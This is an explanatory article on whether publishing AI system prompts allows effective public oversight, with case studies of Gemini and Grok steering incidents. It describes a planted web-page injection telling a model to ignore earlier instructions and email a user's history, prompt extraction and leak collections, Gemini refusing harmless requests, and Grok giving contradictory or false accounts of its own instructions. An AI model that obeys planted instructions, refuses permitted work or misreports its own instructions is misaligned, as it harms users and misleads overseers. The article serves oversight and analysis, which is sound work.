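# Does publishing AI system prompts produce effective public oversight?

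## What is a system prompt, and which companies publish theirs?

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before the user's messages to tell its AI model how to behave. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on large language models, which produce a reply by continuing the text they receive. Users see their own messages and the model's replies, but the model also receives the system prompt at the start of every conversation. The prompt may set a tone, supply today's date, list subjects to refuse or name products to recommend.

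Most companies keep these instructions confidential, and some tell their models to refuse when a user asks to see them. A few companies publish theirs. Some campaigners and lawmakers want to require publication because they think outsiders would then catch instructions that harm users or serve the company at the users' expense. Part of the appeal is that system prompts are written in ordinary prose. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that people of many backgrounds could in principle read and criticise a system prompt, whereas the other methods of shaping a model's values are opaque to non-specialists. They also note that a company can change its prompt quickly. Within months, Anthropic's prompt for Claude went from allowing some sexual or violent themes in creative writing to prohibiting graphic content of that kind.

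### How the instructions reach the model

Suppose a furniture shop puts an assistant on its website, built on a model that it rents from an AI company. The shop might write this system prompt (the example is invented):

> You are the assistant for Harlow & Finch, a furniture shop. Today is 3 November 2026. Keep answers under four sentences. If a customer asks for something cheaper, recommend our own budget range and do not name other shops.

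A customer then asks where to find a cheap oak table. The shop's software joins its instructions, the question and anything else the model needs into one long text, with markers that show where each part begins and what kind of source it comes from. The model processes the shop's instructions as words, just as it processes the question, and tends to follow them because its maker trained it to give that part of the text more weight. It recommends the shop's budget table, and the customer sees no sign that an instruction ruled out the competition. When the customer asks a second question, the model processes the whole text again, including the instructions.

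That last instruction is an example of steering, which is any deliberate choice by a company that pushes a model's answers in a particular direction. The four-sentence limit is also steering, but few customers would mind it.

Products usually combine several sets of instructions. The model's maker may supply one set and the deploying company another. Each tool the model can call, such as a web search, comes with a description of what it does and when to use it, and the user adds requests. Because these instructions can conflict, developers train models to rank them. Neumann and colleagues reproduce a ranking that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, with the system message at the top, the user's message below it, and text returned by tools at the bottom. In the accompanying example, a user asks for a basketball score and the model searches the web. One of the results contains a planted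 instruction to ignore all earlier instructions and email the user's conversation history to an attacker. A model that follows the ranking ignores the planted instruction and reports the score. OpenAI calls its own ranking the chain of command, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists it as the platform (OpenAI itself), then the developer, then the user.

A layer can be hidden even from the company that builds on the model. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison, who keeps a public record of system prompts, queried OpenAI's GPT-5 through its API, the interface that other firms' software uses to reach a model. He gave it a single instruction, to speak French, and asked for the current date. GPT-5 gave the right date in French, so some text he had not written must have supplied the date. Likewise, if the furniture shop published its whole prompt, its customers would still not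 see any text the model's maker had added before it.

### Shaping answers without the prompt

Companies have other means of shaping answers, and three terms cover most of what matters.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples or rewards. It changes the numbers inside the model, so the model behaves differently without any visible instruction. The furniture shop could fine-tune its assistant on thousands of sample conversations that praise its own tables and then delete the line about other shops.

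A retrieval filter is a rule or ranking that determines which documents or search results reach the model before it answers. If the shop's search tool drops every page from a rival, the assistant won't get any of the rival's tables in its results to mention, even if the prompt contains nothing about rivals.

A model specification is a document that states how a company intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the best-known example. Such a document can run to tens of thousands of words, and companies apply it mainly by using it as a target in training.

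### Who publishes system prompts

Anthropic has published its prompts the longest. It began with its Claude apps in August 2024, with a dated entry for each version and a commitment to log changes. By June 2026 the archive covered thirteen models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The entries are detailed enough to show small policy changes. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) found that the newer prompt had a much longer section on child safety, a new passage on eating disorders, and permission for Claude to decline when someone demands a one-word answer on a contested issue. It also omitted a sentence naming Donald Trump as the current president, apparently because the newer model's training data already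 covered this.

Anthropic acknowledges some of the archive's limits. On its undated documentation page, *System prompts*, the company describes the published text for current models as one version of the core prompt. Claude receives that version only in certain conversations where it cannot search the web. In all other app conversations, Claude uses versions that are not on the page. Updates to the prompt do not apply to the API, through which other companies use Claude, and the published text omits the tool descriptions. The Future of Life Institute's entry records the API and tool gaps but not the unpublished versions, so even Anthropic, the company with the best record, discloses less than the comparison implies.

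xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, followed in May 2025. After what it described as an unauthorised change to the prompt of its Grok chatbot, it promised to post Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* presented this as a first for a frontier AI company, although Anthropic had started nine months earlier. In one respect xAI went further than Anthropic. Its repository includes the text that xAI itself inserts ahead of other developers' instructions when they use Grok through the API, as well as prompts for the Grok chat assistant and for the Grok bot on the social network X.

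The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies in November 2025. It credited Anthropic and xAI with disclosing their system prompts, and found no disclosure at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In its summer 2026 edition, the institute added the French company Mistral and found no disclosure there or at the same six companies. That edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it would not cover a company that began publishing after that date.

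Some of the seven companies let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) noted that whoever runs a downloaded copy of a DeepSeek or Meta model chooses its system prompt. This doesn't help people who use the companies' own websites and apps, because neither company disclosed the prompt for its hosted service.

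Sources disagree about whether xAI still publishes its prompts. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI laboratory to publish the prompts for its chat products, but two months later the Future of Life Institute still listed xAI as a company that regularly releases the full text. Willison knew about xAI's GitHub repository, since he had written in July 2025 that the company's manual way of updating it was "clearly not adequate for the job". The repository's update dates probably explain the disagreement. On xAI's GitHub page, where the company now appears as SpaceXAI, other projects show changes as late as 10 September 2026, but the collection of Grok prompts was last updated on 18 November 2025, one day after the date on the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which accompanied a new model. (The Future of Life Institute dates the last update to December 2025.) By GitHub's date,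 the collection had not been updated for five months when Willison wrote, and for almost ten by September 2026. xAI has published prompts, but the text on GitHub may not be the text Grok now receives, so Willison's description is more accurate about current practice.

The following table gives each company's position on publishing the system prompts for its chat products. It is based on the Future of Life Institute's evidence up to June 2026, with updates from Anthropic's and xAI's own pages.

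| Company | System prompt for its chat product | Model specification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt per current model; archive since August 2024 | Published in 2023; new version January 2026 |
| xAI | On GitHub since May 2025; no update since November 2025 | None |
| OpenAI | None | Published since May 2024; six versions by December 2025 |
| Meta | None | Promised |
| Google DeepMind | None | None |
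| DeepSeek | None | None |
| Z.ai | None | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | None |
| Mistral | None | None |

Several companies release the full source code, including prompts, of their coding tools, which run on a developer's own computer and call on a model to write and edit software. OpenAI's instructions for its Codex tool are public, so Willison could quote a line from April 2026 forbidding GPT-5.5 to talk about goblins, gremlins and pigeons unless the user's query clearly called for them. Mistral published the prompts of its Vibe coding tool in December 2025. xAI did the same for Grok Build in July 2026, after researchers found the tool uploading users' entire code repositories. According to Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), a Chinese press report on the release, the main prompt does not require secrecy, but the prompts for its subordinate agents, now public on GitHub,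 forbid them to reveal their instructions to users.

Anthropic's Claude Code, by contrast, was closed source when Willison compared such tools in December 2025, so OpenAI was the more open of the two on coding tools, the reverse of their positions on chat products. The Future of Life Institute's finding of "no transparency" at OpenAI and Mistral is too sweeping if coding tools count, but it holds for the chat products, where the public asks about elections, illness and what to buy, and where hidden steering would reach the most people.

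### A published prompt and a published specification

OpenAI does not disclose ChatGPT's system prompt, but it publishes one of the most detailed specifications in the industry, the Model Spec. The Future of Life Institute puts it at about 28,000 words and lists six dated versions between May 2024 and December 2025. According to the institute, human raters use the Model Spec to judge which of a model's answers is better, some models learn to reason over its text before they reply, and a set of test questions measures how well a model adheres to it. Anthropic's counterpart is Claude's constitution, which it uses at various stages of training.

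A system prompt is an input, so a complete and current copy shows the words the model received on a given day. A specification describes the behaviour the company wanted when it trained the model. Even if the company was sincere, the training may not have produced that behaviour.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Model Spec also contains the company's public commitments about how it intends to train its models, which go beyond behaviour anyone can directly measure.

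In 2025 a user named Richard Weiss extracted from Claude Opus 4.5 a text of about 14,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) describing Claude's character and whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic confirmed that the text was authentic and had been used in training. Claude had learned the text that way, and the system prompt Anthropic published for Opus 4.5 did not include it.

Published rules and published system prompts help critics catch steering in different ways. In its summary of the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda", which gives critics a standard to hold the company to. To check whether ChatGPT's current prompt contains a line that breaks this rule, they need to see the prompt itself. A regulator may want both, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the system prompt as one component of the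 specification that signatories supply.

### What would count as effective public oversight

Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders read it, but effective public oversight also requires them to notice problematic steering (detection), trace it to its cause (attribution) and bring about a correction. Publication can also prevent problematic steering if a company leaves the steering out for fear of exposure (deterrence). Steering is problematic when it harms users or serves the company at their expense. This excludes harmless rules such as limits on response length.

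In the furniture shop example, detection might begin with a customer noticing that the assistant never names a cheaper rival, or with a reader finding the instruction in the published prompt. Attribution means establishing that the instruction causes the omission, since fine-tuning or a retrieval filter could have the same effect. Correction follows if complaints, press coverage or a regulator lead the shop to change what the assistant does. Deleting the instruction would not be enough if the assistant still left out rivals for another reason. Deterrence is the hardest of these to observe, because when it works, the shop never writes the instruction.

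The relevant outsiders are people without privileged access, such as journalists, researchers, competitors and ordinary users. A company's own staff may also protect users by catching a bad prompt before release, but they can do this whether or not the company publishes its prompts.

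## Why might publication help, and what does it add to prompts that leak anyway?

The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* made the case for publication in May 2025, just after xAI's Grok had begun inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. The project is a group of forecasters who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that the prompt is the easiest place to bias a model because someone with access can change it quickly. Retraining means turning new goals into thousands of sample questions and answers and running the model through them, often for weeks or months. The forecasters think this is too slow for a chief executive acting on impulse, and that the most flagrant abuses up to then had therefore come through prompts. If the prompt is public, outsiders can see any biased line that someone adds.

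In the forecasters' examples, a chat assistant might respond to a sad user by recommending a particular company's antidepressant, and a later version of Grok might guide people towards Elon Musk's opinions too subtly for them to notice. In the longer term, a company might instruct a superintelligent system to obey its chief executive even when the orders are unethical. The forecasters want outsiders to have the chance to object before such a system is in use.

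All this assumes that the company publishes the text it uses. The AI Futures Project relies on ordinary corporate law to discourage companies from publishing a false version. Carmakers could lie about emissions and food companies about calories, but most companies are honest about most things, because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. An employee who knew of a secret second version could report it. The project wants laws that protect whistleblowers, and it expects that a company caught this way would face at least a charge of securities fraud. How well this works depends on how likely it is that someone who knows will speak up.

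The project also concedes that a patient company could circumvent prompt disclosure by fine-tuning its model instead, which would also make the bias subtler. It therefore asks companies to publish their model specifications as well, since outsiders could not realistically sort through the whole training process. It would let companies redact dangerous details, such as a list of little-known bomb-making techniques, if they explain each redaction and give the public a reason to trust it, for example by having outside experts read the hidden passage. The project acknowledges in a footnote that the Grok instruction may have entered through a peripheral tool, in which case a public prompt would not have exposed it.

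Renée DiResta, who researches online propaganda, reached a similar view the same week. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, she called for visible prompts with a version history, audit trails of what models produce, and disclosure when companies manually adjust a model in response to the news, a regulator or an executive. Just before she sent the piece out, xAI announced that it would publish Grok's prompts, and she added that this might be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". xAI did stop updating the GitHub collection after about six months, although the dates alone don't show why.

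### Detection, attribution and deterrence

Advocates argue that publishing prompts helps people detect problems, attribute them and deter them, though each aim requires something different of a published prompt. Detection depends on a reader recognising a problem in the text, possibly before any user has noticed odd behaviour.

When people notice odd behaviour in an AI system, they can check its prompt for a cause. If the prompt contains no relevant instruction, they have reason to look elsewhere, but finding a plausible instruction does not prove that it caused the behaviour. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users to an absurd degree. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after OpenAI's first fix. OpenAI had removed an instruction to "match the user's vibe", which looked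 like the cause. OpenAI later confirmed that it was not. The new prompt was a temporary workaround while the company withdrew the updated model.

The AI Futures Project leans most heavily on deterrence, since it expects publicity to stop companies from trying.

### How often would detection lead to a correction?

If a company adds a problematic instruction to its prompt, five steps must succeed in sequence before publication gets the instruction removed. The figures in this table are illustrative, and each applies only if the earlier steps succeeded.

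| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes the full text | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Someone reads the change | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| The reader sees what it does | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Other people believe the reader | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| The company corrects it | 0.7 | 0.20 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.2. Each step has at least an even chance of succeeding, yet about four out of five problematic instructions would remain. On these figures, making it certain that someone reads the change would raise the result only to 0.22, while raising the chance that the reader understands it from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the result to 0.36. If the chance that anyone reads a small company's prompt, such as the furniture shop's, is 0.05, the result falls to about 0.01.

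An average also obscures the difference between crude and subtle instructions. Publication is likely to catch crude ones far more often, because a line ordering a model to praise the company's owner is easy to spot, understand and believe. Readers could miss, misunderstand or doubt a line that slightly changes which sources the model relies on.

The calculation so far covers only steering done through prompts. Suppose companies make 100 attempts at problematic steering, half of them through prompts. With a success rate of 0.2, readers get 10 of those 50 corrected, and 90 of the 100 remain.

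Companies may also respond to publication by moving their steering out of the prompt. If they shift 30 of the 50 prompt cases into fine-tuning or retrieval filters, only 20 remain in view. Readers get 4 of these corrected and 96 cases persist, many of them now harder to find. But training takes longer than writing a prompt and involves more staff, some of whom may object, so companies may abandon some cases instead. If they abandon 15 of the 30 and move the other 15, readers still get 4 corrected, and 81 persist. Because readers catch the same four instructions in both scenarios, we can't tell from the number of public catches whether companies abandoned the steering or moved it.

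Deterrence can work even when the chain usually breaks, because the company decides what to put in the prompt before anyone reads it and only has to expect some chance of damaging exposure. Deterrence also doesn't depend on the final step, in which the company changes the prompt, because a scandal hurts the company either way. In the table, the chance of being exposed and believed is 0.29. If the company would lose ten times as much from a scandal as it would gain from the instruction, its expected loss is almost three times the gain, and a company that weighs the two will leave the instruction out. Some people must still read the prompts, or companies will learn that they are unlikely to be exposed. An owner who doesn't mind criticism may include the instruction anyway.

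### What official publication adds to leaked copies

Outsiders already read many prompts that companies have never released. Enthusiasts get models to reveal them, a practice called prompt extraction, and collect the results on GitHub. One such collection dates from May 2023 and has about 15,000 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like, according to Star History's *jujumilk3/leaked-system-prompts*. A larger one had 70,500 stars and 22 contributors in 2026, according to Trendshift's *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks*, and covered models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Its introduction, Mintlify's *System Prompts Leaks*, lists prompts for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, along with tool instructions and archived versions, and gives transparency as a reason for sharing them.

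Leaked copies are often more complete than official ones. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt*, counted 16,739 words in a copy of Claude's prompt that an enthusiast had extracted that May, against 2,218 for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT. Later that month Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, used a leaked copy to read the tool descriptions that Anthropic's official page omits. The search tool's instructions alone ran to 6,471 tokens and included strict limits on quotation and an order to "Never apologize or admit to any copyright infringement even if accused by the user". The stated reason is that Claude is not a lawyer, but Anthropic also has an obvious interest in Claude not making such admissions.

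Official archives show more precisely than leaked copies when a prompt was in use. Anthropic's dated entries let Willison arrange the archive as a timeline and compare any two models. A volunteer's copy shows only that the text was in use when the volunteer captured it. If a company adds a line on Monday and removes it on Wednesday, a leaked collection may never include it. In the ChatGPT flattery episode, other observers reported that the suspected line was much older than the fault. A dated official archive would have shown this immediately and prevented the false lead.

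Disclosure rules do not necessarily produce such an archive. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 research papers on system-level instructions and compared them with government policies. Some of those papers report that frequent prompt changes make it hard to tell which version was active at a given time. Under the European Union's code of practice, providers give the prompt to the teams that evaluate their models, but Neumann and colleagues note that the code does not require version numbers, change logs or a fresh evaluation when the prompt changes.

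Leaked prompts are hard to authenticate. When Fortune (2025) reported on the flattery episode, it had to attribute the wording of ChatGPT's revised prompt to Pliny, a pseudonymous leaker. Models sometimes invent text, and the AI Futures Project warned that the instruction Grok had recited about South Africa might be a hallucination. LeakHub, a site for sharing leaked prompts, marks a text as verified once two different users have confirmed it. This is useful evidence because an invented text would probably vary between attempts. But the users' texts would also match if the company had instructed its model to recite a harmless prompt whenever anyone asks, a possibility raised by a reader of the AI Futures Project post. Official publication shows that the company vouches for the text, but it doesn't prove that the model receives it.

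That endorsement also gives the text legal weight. A company can decline to comment on a leaked prompt, but if it knowingly publishes a false one, it has made a misleading statement. Legislators can attach further consequences to official text. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate that June, would shield AI developers from civil liability for errors that occur when doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals use their products to serve clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish documentation that includes the system prompt and any other text the model receives out of the user's sight. That definition is wide enough to cover the tool descriptions missing from Anthropic's page, but leaked copies would not satisfy the requirement.

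The bill gives developers 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version of the product. A developer can change a prompt many times in that period, and the bill does not specify whether a prompt edit alone counts as a new version. A developer that misses the deadline loses its protection only if the missing update causes harm.

### Companies' reasons for secrecy

Neumann and colleagues list several reasons companies and researchers give for keeping prompts confidential: to protect proprietary information, to defend the model against attacks, and to keep people from reading the safety rules and finding ways round them.

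OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, says in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. If a prompt contains a password, the developer's mistake was putting it there. Attackers can also work out many of a prompt's restrictions without seeing its exact wording, by using the product and watching how it responds. Researchers have not settled the security question, though. In the literature that Neumann and colleagues reviewed, some papers warn that disclosure could directly undermine a system's integrity, while others report that extraction succeeds at consistently high rates across models.

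A related worry is that users will game the rules. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day and loans to $10,000. An attacker who learns these limits might try to get around them. OWASP recommends that the bank enforce them in separate software, where talking to the chatbot cannot change them. Knowing the daily limit would then not help a customer exceed it.

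This remedy doesn't cover rules that work only if users don't know about them. Suppose the furniture shop tells its assistant to offer a 10% discount to anyone who threatens to shop elsewhere. Once the shop publishes this rule, customers will make the threat just to get the discount. The shop therefore has a commercial reason to hide the rule, but customers who pay full price have an equally good reason to want to see it.

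The trade-secret objection has reached the courts, but they have not resolved it. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor called Pathway Medical in February 2025 for allegedly extracting its system prompt. OpenEvidence called the prompt one of its "crown jewels", according to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026*. JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* reports Pathway's reply that questioning a product through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering. Information that others can readily ascertain does not qualify as a trade secret. Chambers explains that companies can protect a program's source code after selling the program because customers cannot easily recover the code from it. A system prompt is harder to protect if users can get the model to output it.

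No judge ruled on the question. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence withdrew the case after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence was also suing Doximity, but 何 (2026) reported in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* that OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim in that case and relied on computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment instead. The two companies settled in October 2026 while they were still exchanging evidence.

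Lawmakers have tended to accept that some secrets deserve protection. In April 2026 Representative Don Beyer, who was working on a disclosure bill for the largest AI models, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that he didn't want companies "giving away their secret sauce". But exemptions can grow. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that companies have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and the algorithms that inform criminal sentences. To limit this, the Lummis bill would allow redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety, each with a written justification. A hidden instruction to favour the company's own products might still qualify for redaction, because it is commercially valuable and arguably has nothing to do with safety.

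Advocates of publication can also reply that secrecy rarely lasts. As Willison put it, "you can't stop a system prompt from leaking". For well-known products, leaks weaken the commercial case for confidentiality more than they weaken the case for publication. A competitor looking for ideas can use a leaked copy even if a few sentences are wrong, but a journalist or regulator who accuses a company of steering its users needs a text the company cannot disown.

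Collections of leaked prompts mostly cover famous chatbots and coding tools. Enthusiasts have little reason to extract the prompts used by a furniture shop, a letting agent or a regional bank, so those prompts may stay secret much longer. Compulsory publication would reveal the most new text in these cases, but outsiders are least likely to read that text.

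## What has public reading of prompts caught so far?

Five cases between February 2024 and July 2025 are documented well enough to show where the steering occurred and how people discovered it. The first involved Google's Gemini, and the other four involved xAI's Grok. Someone clearly discovered the problem by reading the instruction in only one case. In the others, people first noticed odd pictures, replies or searches, although in one of these, outsiders were already criticising the published prompt when the worst replies appeared.

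### Gemini's image instructions, February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini app around the start of February 2024. Gemini rewrote each user's request before passing it to Imagen 2, the model that drew the picture. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reported that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary", which the user had not typed and could not see. Image models tended to draw chief executives as white men, and inserting such terms was a known remedy; OpenAI had announced a similar technique for its DALL-E image generator in July 2022. But Gemini also varied ethnicity in historical scenes, so people who asked for a German soldier of 1943 or a medieval British king got historically implausible figures.

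Google had not published Gemini's image instructions, but at least one outsider had read them. McKay reported in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* that Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, had posted a way to extract them on LinkedIn about two weeks earlier. Gostev noticed that the instructions explicitly added ethnicities, and suggested that they overcompensated for bias in the training data. His explanation was close to the eventual diagnosis, but Google acted only after the pictures had spread on X. According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, a series of posts drew attention there, and the newsletter Stratechery then noted that Gemini seemed to refuse every request for a picture of a white man. Google switched off images of people on 22 February.

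Gostev's post may have caused little alarm because showing a range of people is a sensible default for most requests. A reader would have had to think of a request like the one for a German soldier to foresee the problem.

Google's explanation did not give the exact cause. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at the company, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was wrong. Raghavan also wrote that the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests. "Tuning" could mean changing the hidden instructions, training the model further, or both, and the post does not mention a prompt.

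### The line about Musk and Trump, February 2025

Within days of its release in February 2025, Grok 3 often named Elon Musk, who owns X, when users asked who spread the most misinformation on X. It also told some users that Musk or Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI fixed the death penalty answers by adding a line to Grok's prompt. Journalists could read the line because Grok would display its instructions on request. Al-Sibai's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources* reports that the line told Grok to answer that an AI is not allowed to choose who deserves the death penalty.

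On the weekend of 22-23 February, a user asked Grok to name the biggest disinformation spreader on X and to show the instructions behind its answer. The instructions included "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to a post reproduced by MacRumors (2025), this line was in the part of the prompt that deals with search results, so it told the model to disregard documents that the search had already found.

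xAI took the line out as soon as users complained. Igor Babuschkin, its head of engineering, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that this person had come from OpenAI and had not absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes his conclusion that "the system is working as it should". Outsiders cannot check his account of who did it, but they could check the correction. Al-Sibai got Grok to display its instructions again and the line had gone. Jones (2025), in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, found that Grok once more gave Musk's name without hesitation.

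This is the clearest success for public reading. Somebody saw the text, understood it at once and persuaded others, and the company removed it within days at most, since Grok 3 was only about a week old. Official publication played no part, because xAI had not yet posted any prompts on GitHub. When Babuschkin spoke of keeping the prompts open, he meant that xAI did not stop users from extracting them. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the prompt nevertheless contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep the text from slipping into ordinary answers.

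The line was also unusually easy to catch. It named the company's owner, so readers could see who benefited without any technical knowledge, and it didn't work very well. In the archived conversation that Jones examined, Grok displayed the order to ignore such sources and still called Musk "a notable contender" for the title. When Jones later asked whether it had ever received such an instruction, Grok first answered no, then described the episode as a blip. A model's statements about its own history are poor evidence, and Babuschkin's confirmation is much stronger.

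The correction did not last. When The Decoder tested the question again on 13 April, neither Grok 2 nor Grok 3 would name Musk or Trump, even after rephrasing and follow-up questions. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The site suspected fine-tuning or some other control on xAI's servers. One journalist's tests cannot settle this, particularly as Grok draws on live search results that change from week to week. If the suspicion is right, readers got the instruction deleted in February, but by April xAI had achieved much the same result without one. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a request for more openness about such controls.

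The Future of Life Institute dates this episode to 2024, but Grok 3 did not exist then. Nolan's article appeared on 24 February 2025, and the OECD's incident record, *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025), gives the same month.

### The "white genocide" replies, May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers people on X. For several hours that day, the bot inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists among them questions about a wrestling match, a baseball player's salary and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern the same day, and CNBC reproduced it.

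No official prompt was available, so observers had to infer the cause. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that two computer scientists thought such a hasty change had probably been made in the system prompt. Grok's own answers conflicted. It told some users that xAI had instructed it to treat white genocide as real, and gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what purported to be the new text, but it told CNBC that it had no such programming.

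xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it confirmed that the prompt was the cause and called the change an "unauthorized modification" by someone who had got round its code review. It did not name the person, and it described the new text only as having "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". By then it had restored the earlier prompt, and someone had deleted many of the replies.

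In the same statement, as published by IT-Online, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could review and comment on every change. It also promised stricter internal review and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI offered publication as a remedy for a scandal that Grok's outputs had already exposed.

If the prompt had been public that Wednesday, people might have known the cause of the problem a day and a half earlier, but only if the altered text had reached the public copy. An employee who evaded review in the middle of the night could have left that copy unchanged. People would not have noticed the problem itself any sooner, because the replies were obvious.

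On 15 May Grok also questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust, and attributed the figure to "mainstream" sources. The text that Grok had recited to Tufekci included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, so The Decoder suggested that the Holocaust answer was an accidental by-product of the same change. This remains a guess because the exact wording is missing, so outsiders cannot test it by giving the model the same instruction and asking about the Holocaust.

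### The "politically incorrect" line, July 2025

The prompts were already on GitHub when the next incident began in July. On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over the weekend, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI added an instruction that Grok should be willing to make "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. Another new instruction was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

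Outsiders read these lines quickly. At 10:53 a.m. New York time on Tuesday 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported complaints that Grok's answers had moved to the right, in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. One user said that Grok had called the election of more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, a non-profit that informs people about what AI can do, traced the shift to the new prompt. He judged it more aggressive than the version from two months earlier, which had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media.

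This is roughly what advocates of publication hope for. Users noticed that the answers had changed, an outsider compared two versions of the prompt and offered an explanation, and a national magazine printed that explanation within about two days of the edit.

That same Tuesday, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", attacked a stranger over a Jewish-sounding surname and recommended Hitler as the person to deal with Jews. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into worse posts. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt that day, and by the afternoon Grok seemed to have stopped posting text replies. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to complain to the European Commission.

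Hansen and the complaining users had identified a political tilt, but their published criticism did not anticipate praise for Hitler. The line required claims to be well substantiated and reads more mildly than what Grok produced. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. To him, the new wording seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material from its training data.

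xAI's own explanation made matters harder for anyone relying on GitHub. It said, as The Decoder reported, that an outdated instruction had slipped into the prompt and led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The wording it blamed included a sentence telling Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for that sentence in the published history and it was not there. Either Grok had received text that xAI did not publish, or xAI's explanation was wrong. The most diligent reader of the repository could not have flagged the sentence that, on the company's account, did much of the damage.

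The cause is still disputed. Most press reports blamed the public line, xAI blamed a wider set of instructions, and Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. These explanations are compatible, since a prompt that encourages bluntness could make a compliant model easier to provoke.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk, July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 on Wednesday 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, and its interface displayed those steps. On Thursday the researcher Jeremy Howard published a test in which he asked whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. Grok reviewed Musk's posts on the subject before it responded. When Willison repeated the test, the displayed steps included a search restricted to Musk's own account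 ("from:elonmusk") for posts that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and Grok treated his view as one of its sources.

AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behaviour. When asked about colonising Mars, Grok began by looking up Musk's latest posts on the subject. For a question about the New York mayoral election, it consulted polls first, then assessed how well the candidates' proposals fitted Musk's vision. It did not turn to Musk's views for most of the questions AFP tried. The Decoder reported that Grok did not search for Musk's opinion when asked about the best type of mango.

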